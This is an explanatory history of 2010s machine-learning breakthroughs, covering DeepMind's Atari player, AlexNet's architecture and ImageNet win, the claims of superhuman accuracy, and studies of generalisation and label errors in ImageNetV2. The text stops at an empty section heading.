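# The machine-learning breakthroughs of the 2010s and how they changed expectations about AI

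## What does it mean for a machine to learn, and what could machines not do in 2010?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs get their abilities from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The idea is about as old as AI, but for decades the programs that impressed the public were mostly hand-built. Between 2012 and 2019, learned programs overtook hand-built ones at naming the objects in photographs, beat the best human players of the board game Go, and reached the top ranks of two complicated video games, StarCraft II and Dota 2. One program ranked promising materials after training only on scientific abstracts.

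### Knowledge put in by hand

The most famous AI success before this period was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. Its designers described their approach in slides for Hot Chips, a conference for chip engineers. They planned to build in every evaluation term (a scored feature of a position, such as an exposed king) from the chess books, add more terms for each known weakness of computer players, and leave room to fix weaknesses found later. The machine's 30 computers, with 16 chess chips each, searched about 200 million positions a second, but the chess judgement used to evaluate those positions came from people.

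This works when experts can say what matters, as chess players largely can, but photographs are harder. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a *Nature* review of the field, give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that resembles a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have very little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose, against similar backgrounds, may be nearly identical. A program that tells a Samoyed from a white wolf has to ignore pose, lighting and background but still respond to small differences in the animal, and nobody can write down a rule for doing that in terms of pixels.

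The usual answer was a compromise, which LeCun dates in his lecture slides to the late 1950s. Engineers designed a "feature extractor" by hand, a program that turned the pixels into a shorter list of measurements. Only the last step, a simple classifier that weighed those measurements, learned from data. Designing good features took a great deal of engineering and knowledge of the subject, and the classifier depended entirely on those features.

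Deep learning, the approach behind most of the results in this history, replaces the hand-designed extractor with many layers that all learn. In an image network, the first layer typically learns to respond to edges, the second to small arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects and then whole objects, without an engineer specifying any of these features.

### How a network adjusts its weights

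A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds the results and passes the sum through a function. A common function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. By 2015 a typical deep-learning system could have hundreds of millions of weights.

Training means finding weights that make the outputs right. The standard method, gradient descent, works out whether the error would rise or fall if each weight went up by a tiny amount, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. LeCun compares this to walking down a mountain in fog, always following the steepest slope and hoping to reach the village in the valley.

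To see the arithmetic, suppose a program predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance in miles by a single weight, w. The first training example is a 2-mile ride that cost $3, and w starts at an arbitrary value of 0.5.

- The prediction is 0.5 × 2 = $1, which is $2 too low. A common measure of error is half the square of the difference, here ½ × 2² = 2.
- The slope of that error with respect to w is (prediction − correct fare) × distance, or (1 − 3) × 2 = −4. The minus sign means that raising w lowers the error.
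- The program moves w against the slope by a small fraction of it, say one tenth. The new weight is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.
- The prediction is now $1.80 and the error has fallen from 2 to 0.72.

A second step takes w to 1.14 and the error to about 0.26. Further steps bring w ever closer to 1.5, where the prediction is exactly $3.

A deep network does the same for all its weights at once. It is hard to tell how much a weight in an early layer contributed to an error at the output. Backpropagation calculates this with the chain rule of calculus, working backwards from the output one layer at a time. In practice, programmers feed the network a few examples, adjust the weights, feed it a few more, and stop when the average error no longer falls.

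They then measure performance on a test set, a batch of examples they kept out of training. This matters because a program could score perfectly on its training set by storing every answer, but it would then be useless on any ride that was not in it.

### Where the training signal comes from

Supervised learning is training on examples that include the correct answer. The taxi program learned this way, and so did AlexNet, the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. To build a classifier for houses, cars, people and pets, engineers collect a large set of labeled images. The network gives every category a score, and training raises the score of the right one. Labeling takes human time, and each label carries little information. *Deep Learning for AI*, the 2021 Turing Award lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, says that a label conveys at most log₂(N) bits on average when there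 are N categories, which is about ten bits for a thousand categories.

Unsupervised learning uses no answers and takes its training signal from the data itself. A network might have to rebuild an image from a compressed version, or fill in a word deleted from a sentence (now usually called self-supervised learning). The rebuilt image has little value in itself, but a network that rebuilds images well has learned regularities that can help with another task for which labels are scarce. Training on text can produce word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Bengio and colleagues point out that if the lists for Tuesday and Thursday nearly match, what the network learns about one day carries over to the other. The 2019 work on materials used such embeddings.

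In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a reward, such as a change in a game's score, but isn't told which action would have been right. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes why this was hard to combine with neural networks. The reward may be rare and noisy, and may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it. Successive moments in a game are closely alike, while most deep-learning methods assume independent examples. The data also change as the program learns, because its new behavior leads to different situations.

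### DeepMind's Atari player

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, had already succeeded in this way, reaching a superhuman level through self-play (training on games against itself). Attempts to do the same in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers came to see backgammon as a special case, perhaps because the dice force a player to explore. Other researchers showed that combining neural networks with this family of methods could make the estimates diverge instead of settling, and most work moved to simpler models.

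Mnih and his co-authors at DeepMind, then a small London company, went back to neural networks. They tested their program on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and other games for the Atari 2600, a home console. The program received only what a human player would have: the picture, the score, a signal that the game was over, and the list of possible joystick actions.

The software shrank each colour frame to a grey square of 84 by 84 pixels and stacked the last four, since a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. The network used this stack to calculate one number for each available action (4 to 18, depending on the game). Each number was an estimate of the total future reward, with later points counting for less, if the player took that action now and played as well as possible afterwards. The program chose the action with the highest number, except for a share of moves it made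 at random to explore. That share fell from all moves at the start of training to one in ten.

There is no list of correct values for these estimates, so the program had to produce its own targets from the following rule:

target = r + γ × (highest estimate for the next situation)

Here r is the reward just received and γ (gamma) is a discount factor. Suppose the network valued an action at 8 and the action earned 1 point. If the best action in the next situation has an estimated value of 10 and γ is 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Gradient descent then nudges the 8 towards 10, using the same squared-error arithmetic as in the taxi example. Early targets are mostly wrong, but the points are real, so over many repetitions accurate values spread backwards from the moments of scoring to the moves that led to them.

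The program also kept its last million frames of play in memory and trained on random samples from them, a technique called experience replay. This broke up runs of near-identical frames and averaged the training over many past styles of play. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that the program's performance deteriorated severely without it.

In the 2013 preprint the program beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. The fuller version, which appeared in *Nature* in February 2015 as *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, covered 49 games. Its scale for comparing them sets random play at 0% and a professional games tester at 100%:

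100 × (program's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

If random play earns 200 points in a game and the tester earns 1,000, a program with 800 points stands at 75%. That was the paper's threshold for play "comparable" to a human's, and the program met it in 29 of the 49 games. The threshold is lenient, and it treats the scores of one profession, game testers, as the standard for good play. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a long series of correct moves to earn the first points, the program did no better than random play. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits a 2020 paper with success across 57 Atari games, using an added controller that managed the learning in each.

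DeepMind's method was general enough to use the same design and settings for every game. But DeepMind trained a new network for each game, and a network that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong.

### New cases and new kinds of cases

Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data, and a test set is used to measure it. The taxi program shows the limits of this measurement. Suppose the true fare is $1 to get in plus $1 a mile, and every ride in the records is a city trip of between 1.5 and 2.5 miles. A weight of 1.5 describes fares incorrectly, but on rides of that length it is never off by more than 25 cents. If the programmer shuffles the records, trains on most of them and tests on the rest, the score will look excellent. But if a passenger then asks to go to the airport, 20 miles away, the program will predict $30 when the fare is $21.

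The airport trip is an example of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it is used on. The test set could not have revealed the problem because it contained only short rides. A random sample from a pool of cases gives a fair estimate of the average error on that pool, and a larger sample gives a more precise estimate, but adding more short rides would not show how the system performs on a trip to the airport.

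Nearly every benchmark of the 2010s took its training and test examples from the same shuffled set of records. This method assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Bengio and colleagues, three of the people most responsible for deep learning's success, call that assumption unrealistic in the real world and say that the best systems tend to do worse outside the laboratory. The size of the drop varies from case to case and has to be measured by experiment.

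### The mood around 2010

Neural networks were half a century old in 2010 and had twice fallen out of favour. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a short history for the Computer History Museum, begins with Frank Rosenblatt, the Cornell psychologist who in 1958 introduced an electronic network designed to recognise images such as letters. These networks had one layer of adjustable weights, which was too few, and researchers had no good way to train more. By the early 1970s most AI researchers had rejected them. Interest returned in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train several layers, but it faded again in the 1990s. Many researchers believed that gradient descent would get stuck at weights that were well short of the best but that any small change would make worse. LeCun and colleagues report that this is rarely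 a problem in large networks.

AI as a whole had its own cycles, which did not coincide with these. Popular histories describe two "AI winters", in the 1970s and the late 1980s, when money and interest dried up. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes the first in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*. According to a summary of his interview with the podcast network TWiT, elite laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon lost easy government money, but membership numbers and conference attendance grew. He accepts the second winter, and in a later column, Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, he blames it on the collapse of a government-funded bubble that had formed largely around expert systems, which were programs of hand-written rules. So people in 2010 had reason to be cautious, because both camps had promised too much.

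Work on neural networks never stopped, even when they were unfashionable. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt applied them to document images in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), and from about 2006 a group around the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research used unsupervised learning to revive interest in deeper networks. In 2009 two graduate students used graphics chips to train a network that slightly beat the record on a standard speech-recognition test.

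Researchers disagree about how neglected the approach was. LeCun and colleagues wrote that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who ran a rival laboratory in Switzerland, objected in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that a network from his group had won a traffic-sign contest in 2011 with results twice as good as those of humans. Both sides have credit at stake. Hsu counts four contest wins for that group's network in 2011, but adds that the datasets were small and the victories did not change the field. The fairest reading seems to be that the method already worked but most computer vision specialists were not using it.

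By 2010, no program had beaten a professional Go player on a full-size board without a head start, and none had learned to play a range of video games from the screen alone. The ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories, began that year, and its best entries improved only slightly over the first two years. The main results that followed are listed below, each with the date of the event or of publication.

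| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest |
| December 2013 | DeepMind's Atari player, seven games (preprint) |
| February 2015 | DeepMind's Atari player, 49 games (*Nature*) |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol at Go |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie at Go |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero learns Go without human games |
| December 2018 | AlphaZero plays chess, shogi and Go (*Science*) |
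| April 2019 | OpenAI Five beats the world champions at Dota 2 |
| July 2019 | Text mining of materials-science abstracts (*Nature*) |
| October 2019 | AlphaStar reaches Grandmaster rank in StarCraft II |

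## How did AlexNet win the 2012 image-recognition contest?

Three researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million weights. Their best entry in the 2012 ImageNet contest failed on 15.3% of the test photographs, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Most of the methods were already known, but the scale was new and depended on a dataset completed three years earlier and on chips designed for 3D graphics.

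### ImageNet and its contest

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet in 2006. Hsu writes that Li wanted pictures for every English noun, though conventional wisdom was against the idea. Her group took its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific (mammal, dog, German shepherd), and collected candidate pictures through web searches. People then had to remove the pictures that didn't match.

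Slides from ImageNet (2017) describe a first attempt that relied on undergraduates. The plan called for 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate pictures for each, and two to five people to check every picture. At the assumed speed of two pictures a second, one person would need more than 12 years without a break to check every picture just twice.

The group turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers saw a definition and a set of pictures, and marked the ones that matched. Several workers voted on each picture, with more votes for hard categories ("Burmese cat") than for easy ones ("cat"). The contest's organisers checked 1,500 test pictures by hand and found five wrong labels, according to their account of the contest, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). By then ImageNet held 14.2 million pictures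 in 21,841 categories.

The yearly contest used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories. In 2012 entrants received about 1.28 million labeled training pictures and 50,000 more to check their progress. The organisers scored them on another 100,000, whose labels they kept secret. PASCAL VOC, the older contest on which this one was modeled, had only 20 categories, including one for dogs, while ImageNet's 2012 list had 120 dog breeds.

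Each picture had only one correct label, even if it showed several things. A program that answered "apple" for a photograph labeled "strawberry" would be marked wrong even if the photograph contained both. So the organisers allowed five guesses per picture and counted an error only if all five were wrong. The share of pictures with such an error is the top-5 error. A top-5 error of 15.3% means that all five guesses were wrong for about 15,300 of the 100,000 pictures.

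The winners in 2010 and 2011 still used hand-designed features. Their errors were 28.2% and 25.8%.

### What a convolution computes

Ilya Sutskever, a graduate student in Toronto, believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and ImageNet offered a way to test this. In 2011 he persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to train a network on it, with Geoffrey Hinton as their supervisor. Krizhevsky had already written software for training convolutional networks on graphics chips and had used it on a much smaller collection of pictures. He extended the software to run on several chips at once and spent a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

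A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across a picture. At each position the program multiplies every weight by the pixel under it and adds up the products. Here is a 3 by 3 filter, followed by a strip of a picture that is dark on the left (0) and bright on the right (9):

```
Filter:        Picture:
-1  0  1       0  0  0  9  9  9
-1  0  1       0  0  0  9  9  9
-1  0  1       0  0  0  9  9  9
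```

- Over the first three columns of the picture, every product is 0, and so is the sum.
- One step to the right, the filter's right-hand column covers three 9s. The sum is 9 + 9 + 9 = 27.
- After another step the middle column also covers 9s, but its weights are 0, so the sum is still 27.
- Over the last three columns, the left-hand column contributes −27 and the right-hand column +27. The sum is 0.

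The output is 0, 27, 27, 0. It is high only where dark meets bright, so this filter detects vertical edges. AlexNet's filters began as random numbers, and gradient descent, rather than a programmer, shaped them along with all the other weights.

Using the same filter across the whole picture saves many weights. Each filter in AlexNet's first layer covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which takes 363 weights, while a unit connected to every number in the input picture would need 150,528. This design assumes that nearby pixels are the most closely related and that a pattern useful in one part of a photograph is useful in the others. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton call these assumptions strong and mostly correct in their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

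### The eight layers

AlexNet has eight layers of learned weights. The first five are convolutional, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters. From the second layer on, the filters slide over the previous layer's outputs instead of pixels, so they can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. A step called max pooling follows the first, second and fifth layers and keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 window. This shrinks the data and makes the exact position of a pattern matter less.

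The last three layers are fully connected, meaning that each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The first two have 4,096 units each. The final one has 1,000, one for each category, and a formula called softmax turns their outputs into probabilities that add up to one. The five most probable categories are the network's five guesses.

Most of AlexNet's 60 million weights are in the first fully connected layer. Each of the five convolutional layers holds no more than 1% of them, yet removing any one made the results worse. The team took this as a sign that depth was important.

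### Training it without memorising the pictures

Older networks usually passed each unit's sum through an S-shaped curve. The curve is nearly flat for large sums, which makes learning by gradient descent very slow. AlexNet used rectified linear units, which replace negative sums with zero. In a trial, a smaller network with these units reached a training error of 25% six times faster than one with an S-shaped curve. The team said they could not have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet without them.

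Each of Krizhevsky's two graphics cards (Nvidia GTX 580s) had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so he put half of the filters on each. The cards exchanged results only at certain layers. Filters in the third layer, for example, took input from both cards, while those in the fourth took input only from their own card. Training took five to six days.

The greater danger was overfitting, or memorising the training pictures. The 1.2 million labels carried about 10 bits each, or some 12 million bits in total, far too few to determine the network's 60 million weights. The team had two main defences against overfitting.

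*Data augmentation* makes extra training examples out of existing ones. The program shrank every picture to 256 by 256 pixels, then trained on random patches of 224 by 224 and their mirror images. This multiplied the training set by 2,048, although the copies were very similar. The program also varied the colours slightly, since an object remains the same object in different light. For the test, it averaged the network's predictions for ten patches of each picture.

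*Dropout* switches off units at random during training. Each time the network processed a training image, every unit in the first two fully connected layers had a 50% chance of being set to zero. Because any of the other units might be off, each unit had to learn features that were useful in combination with many different sets of units. During testing, all units were active and their outputs were halved to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

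The paper gives the effect of several design choices, measured by leaving each one out or replacing it (top-1 error counts only the network's first guess):

| Design choice | Cut in top-1 error (percentage points) | Cut in top-5 error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two cards, compared with a one-card network with half as many filters per convolutional layer | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Damping a unit's output when other filters respond strongly at the same spot | 1.4 | 1.2 |
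| Letting pooling windows overlap | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Varying the colours | over 1 | – |

Krizhevsky and his co-authors give no such figure for dropout or for the random patches. They say only that the network overfitted substantially when either was left out, and that without the patches they would have had to use much smaller networks. These two techniques may well have mattered more than anything in the table.

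### Three error rates for one victory

Entries closed on 30 September 2012, and the organisers released the full results on 13 October, a day after a workshop in Florence. The Toronto team competed under the name SuperVision. Its usually quoted error rate of 15.3% is not the fairest figure to compare with the runner-up's.

- 17.0% is the error of a single network on the 2010 contest's test pictures. The team did most of its experiments on that set because the organisers had published its labels. The winner in 2010 had scored 28.2%.
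- 16.4% is the team's 2012 result using only the training pictures that the contest supplied. It comes from an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions the team combined. The file name on the results page from ImageNet (2012) lists five.
- 15.3% is the 2012 result with extra training pictures from a larger ImageNet release. This ensemble had seven networks.

The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team called ISI, also combined several classifiers, all based on hand-designed features. The like-for-like comparison is therefore between SuperVision's 16.4% error rate and ISI's 26.2%, a gap of almost ten points. Second, third and fourth place were within one point of each other. ImageNet's analysis found SuperVision ahead of ISI in nearly all categories, so its lead did not come from a few easy ones.

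Hsu reports that veteran computer vision researchers at the Florence meeting weren't convinced. Yann LeCun, who had worked on convolutional networks since the 1980s, was there and called the result a turning point. The next contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used convolutional networks.

### The winners after AlexNet

The table shows the winning top-5 error for each year except 2016. The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues and cover only entries that used the supplied training pictures. Those for 2015 and 2017 come from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

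| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (hand-designed features) | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (hand-designed features) | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The organisers changed 321 of the categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, when they added more dog breeds, so the earliest figures are only roughly comparable with the rest.

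Oxford's Visual Geometry Group finished third in 2012 with a system that used hand-designed features. In 2014 it used convolutional networks and came second with a 7.3% error rate. The group wanted to test how much depth alone could achieve, and its networks, known as VGG, had up to 19 layers of weights, compared with AlexNet's eight.

Google's GoogLeNet beat it with a less uniform design that processed its input at several scales. Extra layers compressed the data before the most demanding steps, so the network could be both deeper and wider without much more computation.

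Adding layers eventually makes a plain network harder to train. Residual networks, or ResNets, made far deeper networks practical by using shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to its output. The block then has to learn only the difference between its input and the desired result. If a block receives the value 5 and the best result would be 5.2, it needs to produce just 0.2. If no change is needed, the block can produce zero, which leaves the input as it was.

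In 2017 the organisers retired the classification contest. With errors below 2.5%, there was little left for it to measure.

### Did computers beat people?

In February 2015, Eckel (2015), in *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, announced a top-5 error of 4.94%. The researchers' own paper, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), claimed the first published result better than the human figure of 5.1%. (*Introduction to Computer Vision* gives that honour to ResNet, but ResNet won its contest later that year.)

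Only one person achieved the 5.1% error, according to the organisers' paper, although Andrej Karpathy, a co-author, credits it to "our best annotators" on a web page he wrote. The page let people take the same test, with 13 example pictures for each of the 1,000 categories. The annotator who scored 5.1% practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, at about one a minute. A second annotator, who practised on 100 and labelled 258, had an error of 12.0%.

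A sample of 1,500 pictures leaves a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way. The annotator's true error rate could easily have been anywhere from 4% to 6.2%, so it is unclear whether Microsoft's 4.94% was better. GoogLeNet's error rate on the same pictures was 6.8%, which was worse than the annotator's by a statistically significant amount.

The kinds of mistakes matter more than the totals. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 37% of the annotator's errors to fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, and another 24% to not realising that the right category was on the list. More practice would narrow these gaps in knowledge. Fine distinctions accounted for only 7% of GoogLeNet's errors, but 21% involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem, and 13% involved photographs with colour filters. None of the annotator's errors occurred because an object was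 small or thin. The network also had trouble with drawings, statues and plush toys, which the annotator recognised easily.

The two annotators also tended to get different pictures wrong. Of the 204 pictures both labeled, at least one annotator was right on all but 2.4%, while GoogLeNet got 4.9% wrong. The organisers suggested that a group of people might do considerably better than one person.

"Superhuman" was therefore too strong a word. By 2015 the best networks could sort these photographs into these 1,000 categories about as well as one well-practised person, and later networks made fewer errors. Microsoft's researchers wrote that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general. Later tests with newly collected photographs (ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet) and with deliberately altered ones supported that caution.

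### Data, hardware or algorithm?

Li's dataset, Nvidia's chips and the Toronto network could each have been the decisive ingredient. The contest allows a rough test of these explanations because the rivals shared some of the ingredients.

The amount of training data helps explain why the breakthrough came in 2012 and not ten years earlier. Most earlier labeled collections had only tens of thousands of pictures, and AlexNet came close to overfitting even with 1.2 million. Data cannot explain AlexNet's lead over the runner-up, since both teams had the same training pictures.

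Graphics chips alone weren't enough either. In 2011, a University of Amsterdam team used one to train a classifier on hand-designed features, and the classifier's error was 31.0%. But Krizhevsky and his co-authors say that large convolutional networks were too computationally demanding to train on high-resolution pictures until the chips became powerful enough.

Backpropagation and convolutional networks both dated from the 1980s, and LeCun had used them to read handwritten digits. The refinements with measured top-5 gains add up to about 2.7 points, if they can be added, while AlexNet won by nearly ten. Some of the rest must have come from dropout and the random patches. Much of it probably came from letting a large network learn its own features, which the other leading teams had not done.

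The organisers later measured the effects of data and method separately in a related contest, object detection, where programs must find every object in a picture and draw a box around it. They had the Amsterdam team's 2013 system trained on the larger 2014 dataset, and its score rose from 22.6 to 26.3 (higher is better). The team's improved 2014 method scored 32.0 on the same data, so in that year, at least, better methods contributed more than additional pictures.

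Hsu concludes that data, chips and networks each needed the other two, which fits the evidence well. The AlexNet team predicted in its paper that the results would improve if researchers simply waited for faster chips and bigger datasets, and much of what followed matched that prediction.

### Who was first?

AlexNet was not the first convolutional network to win a contest after training on graphics chips. Schmidhuber's laboratory won its 2011 contests with such a network, built by Dan Cireșan and others and now known as DanNet. The AlexNet paper cites Cireșan's work and describes AlexNet's layout across two graphics cards as somewhat similar to his, except that the two halves of AlexNet exchange information. It also credits earlier work for rectified linear units and dropout.

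"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" makes narrower claims for AlexNet than later accounts do. It calls AlexNet one of the largest convolutional networks to date and reports by far the best results on the ImageNet contest data. Both statements are compatible with DanNet's wins. Hsu goes further, writing that AlexNet brought deep networks, big datasets and graphics chips together for the first time, which is true only if "big" means on the scale of ImageNet. Schmidhuber's laboratory, which built DanNet, has the better claim to the method, but it was the Toronto team's demonstration that changed the minds of computer vision researchers.

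Hsu, writing for the Computer History Museum, says that very few of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and the contest entries support this. The museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025) also goes too far in claiming that very few machine-learning researchers used them.

The museum's announcement accompanied the release of the original program on 20 March 2025. Hsu had approached Krizhevsky about it in 2020, but the code belonged to Google, which had bought the three authors' company, and negotiations took five years. Part of the work was finding the right version, because Krizhevsky had changed the program constantly and many copies online were reconstructions from the paper.

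Other records of the project conflict. The abstract on the conference's website gives AlexNet 500,000 units and an error of 18.9%, while the paper gives 650,000 and 17.0%, so the abstract probably describes an earlier version. University of Toronto's *Neural net behind Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize to be preserved* says that Hinton's students were using graphics chips by the early 2000s. The museum says the late 2000s, which is more plausible because Nvidia didn't release CUDA, the programming system that Krizhevsky used, until 2007. On the division of labour, Hinton told the museum that Sutskever thought they should do the project and Krizhevsky made it work, "and I got the Nobel Prize".

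## Do image classifiers work on photographs outside their benchmark?

Image classifiers do work on photographs outside their benchmark, but less accurately, and how much less depends on how the new photographs differ from the old. ImageNet's test pictures came from the same pool as its training pictures. Between 2013 and 2019, several groups tested classifiers on other kinds of pictures. Accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points on new photographs collected by ImageNet's own method, and by 40 to 45 points on photographs of household objects in unusual poses. Researchers could also make a network misclassify practically any picture by deliberately altering it.

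### A second test set from the same recipe

For most of the decade, researchers compared their networks on the same 50,000 labeled ImageNet pictures. If many teams keep whichever design scores best, some of the winning designs may suit only those pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested for this overfitting with ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new photographs, ten for each category.

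The team collected new pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet had drawn on, choosing ones uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 candidates and marked those that showed a named object. The grids also contained some original ImageNet pictures, so the team could measure the selection frequency of both old and new pictures, meaning the share of workers who marked each one. They then selected new pictures whose frequencies matched those of the originals.

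Every network did worse on the new pictures. The table gives top-1 accuracy, which counts only first guesses. Fisher vectors are a pre-AlexNet method based on hand-designed features.

| System | Original pictures | New pictures | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (best in 2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
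| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. Chance in selecting the pictures cannot explain the drop, because the margin of error for 10,000 pictures is about one point either way.

Overfitting to the old test pictures doesn't explain it well either. Later designs had more chances to adapt to those pictures, so they should have lost more on new ones. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line described the results:

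new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A network that scores 60% on the old pictures should get about 46.4% on the new ones, and a network that scores 80% should get about 68.6%. The better network's lead grows from 20 points to 22. The ranking hardly moved: the top network on the old pictures came third on the new ones, ResNet-152 stayed in 21st place and AlexNet in 64th. So the progress of the 2010s was real, in the sense that a better score on the old test predicted a better score on the new one. (A form of overfitting that cost every network the same amount would escape this test, as the team acknowledged.)

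The remaining possibility was a difference between the pictures themselves. To see how much this could matter, the team drew two more test sets from the same candidates, using stricter rules for selection frequency.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 for every picture | 0.85 | −3.2 |
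| The ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three test sets contain correctly labeled Flickr photographs, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points among them, about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks after AlexNet. A claim of "human-level" accuracy could therefore depend on how strictly the test's creators selected the photographs.

### Were the new pictures harder?

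The team had tried to match the difficulty of the originals, but Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found a flaw in the matching (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). They explain it with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times, about one fair coin in 1,024 will land heads every time. By that measure it matches the rigged coins, but on the next ten flips it will probably land tails about half the time.

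Selection frequencies were noisy because they came from only about ten workers per picture. ImageNet's pictures had already passed one selection for quality and the Flickr candidates had not, so a candidate's high selection frequency was more likely to be due to chance. When Engstrom's team showed the pictures to 40 workers each, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

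The new photographs are slightly less typical, which is a good explanation of why the two sets differ but a weaker defence of the networks, because people did not find the new set harder. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* reports a year-long experiment in which five trained human labelers were equally accurate on both sets, while every network was less accurate on the new one. The best networks of 2020 matched the best labeler overall, but on the 590 categories that are objects rather than living things, the labelers were more accurate by 4% on the original pictures and 10% on the new ones.

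### Wrong labels and missing labels

Another reply to Recht and colleagues is that their test set, ImageNetV2, still allowed only one correct label per picture. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found only one valid label for 50.83% of its pictures, two for 23.85% and more than two for 24.03%.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, rescored 315 networks on both sets, allowing each network as many guesses on a picture as it had valid labels. The gap between the sets shrank substantially, and they concluded that much of it had come from the scoring. Because networks get extra guesses on pictures with several valid labels, the results aren't comparable with ordinary top-1 accuracy. They also cite an estimate that 30.0% of the original pictures and 34.4%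 of the new ones have several valid labels, a difference that looks too small to account for the whole drop.

Many more labels are wrong than the organisers' own check had suggested. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimate that at least 6% are wrong in the validation set, the 50,000 pictures on which most researchers compare networks. In the most thorough recount so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues put the rate at about 12%. They also found that a third of the pictures need more than one label and that 3.8% show nothing from the 1,000 categories.

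The estimates have risen partly because checking has become stricter. Volkov's seven annotators studied related categories together, rewrote unclear definitions and consulted wildlife photographs. They once traced a photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" to a biologist in Utah and relabeled it as a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same. They were not wildlife experts, though, and the computer suggestions they saw as they worked may have influenced some decisions.

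Correcting ImageNet's labels raised the measured accuracy of recent systems more than that of older ones. Accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for networks trained on labeled pictures and by 5–6% for multimodal language models, the chatbots that accept pictures as well as text. One likely reason is that the networks trained on ImageNet had learned its labeling patterns, including the mistakes, while the chatbots had been marked wrong for correct answers.

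That makes the old ranking less informative near the top. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) had already found that gains on the original labels were predicting gains on corrected labels less reliably. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports that nearly half of the best networks' remaining apparent mistakes were not mistakes, but that human reviewers judged 40% of the apparent mistakes obviously wrong.

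### Chairs on their sides

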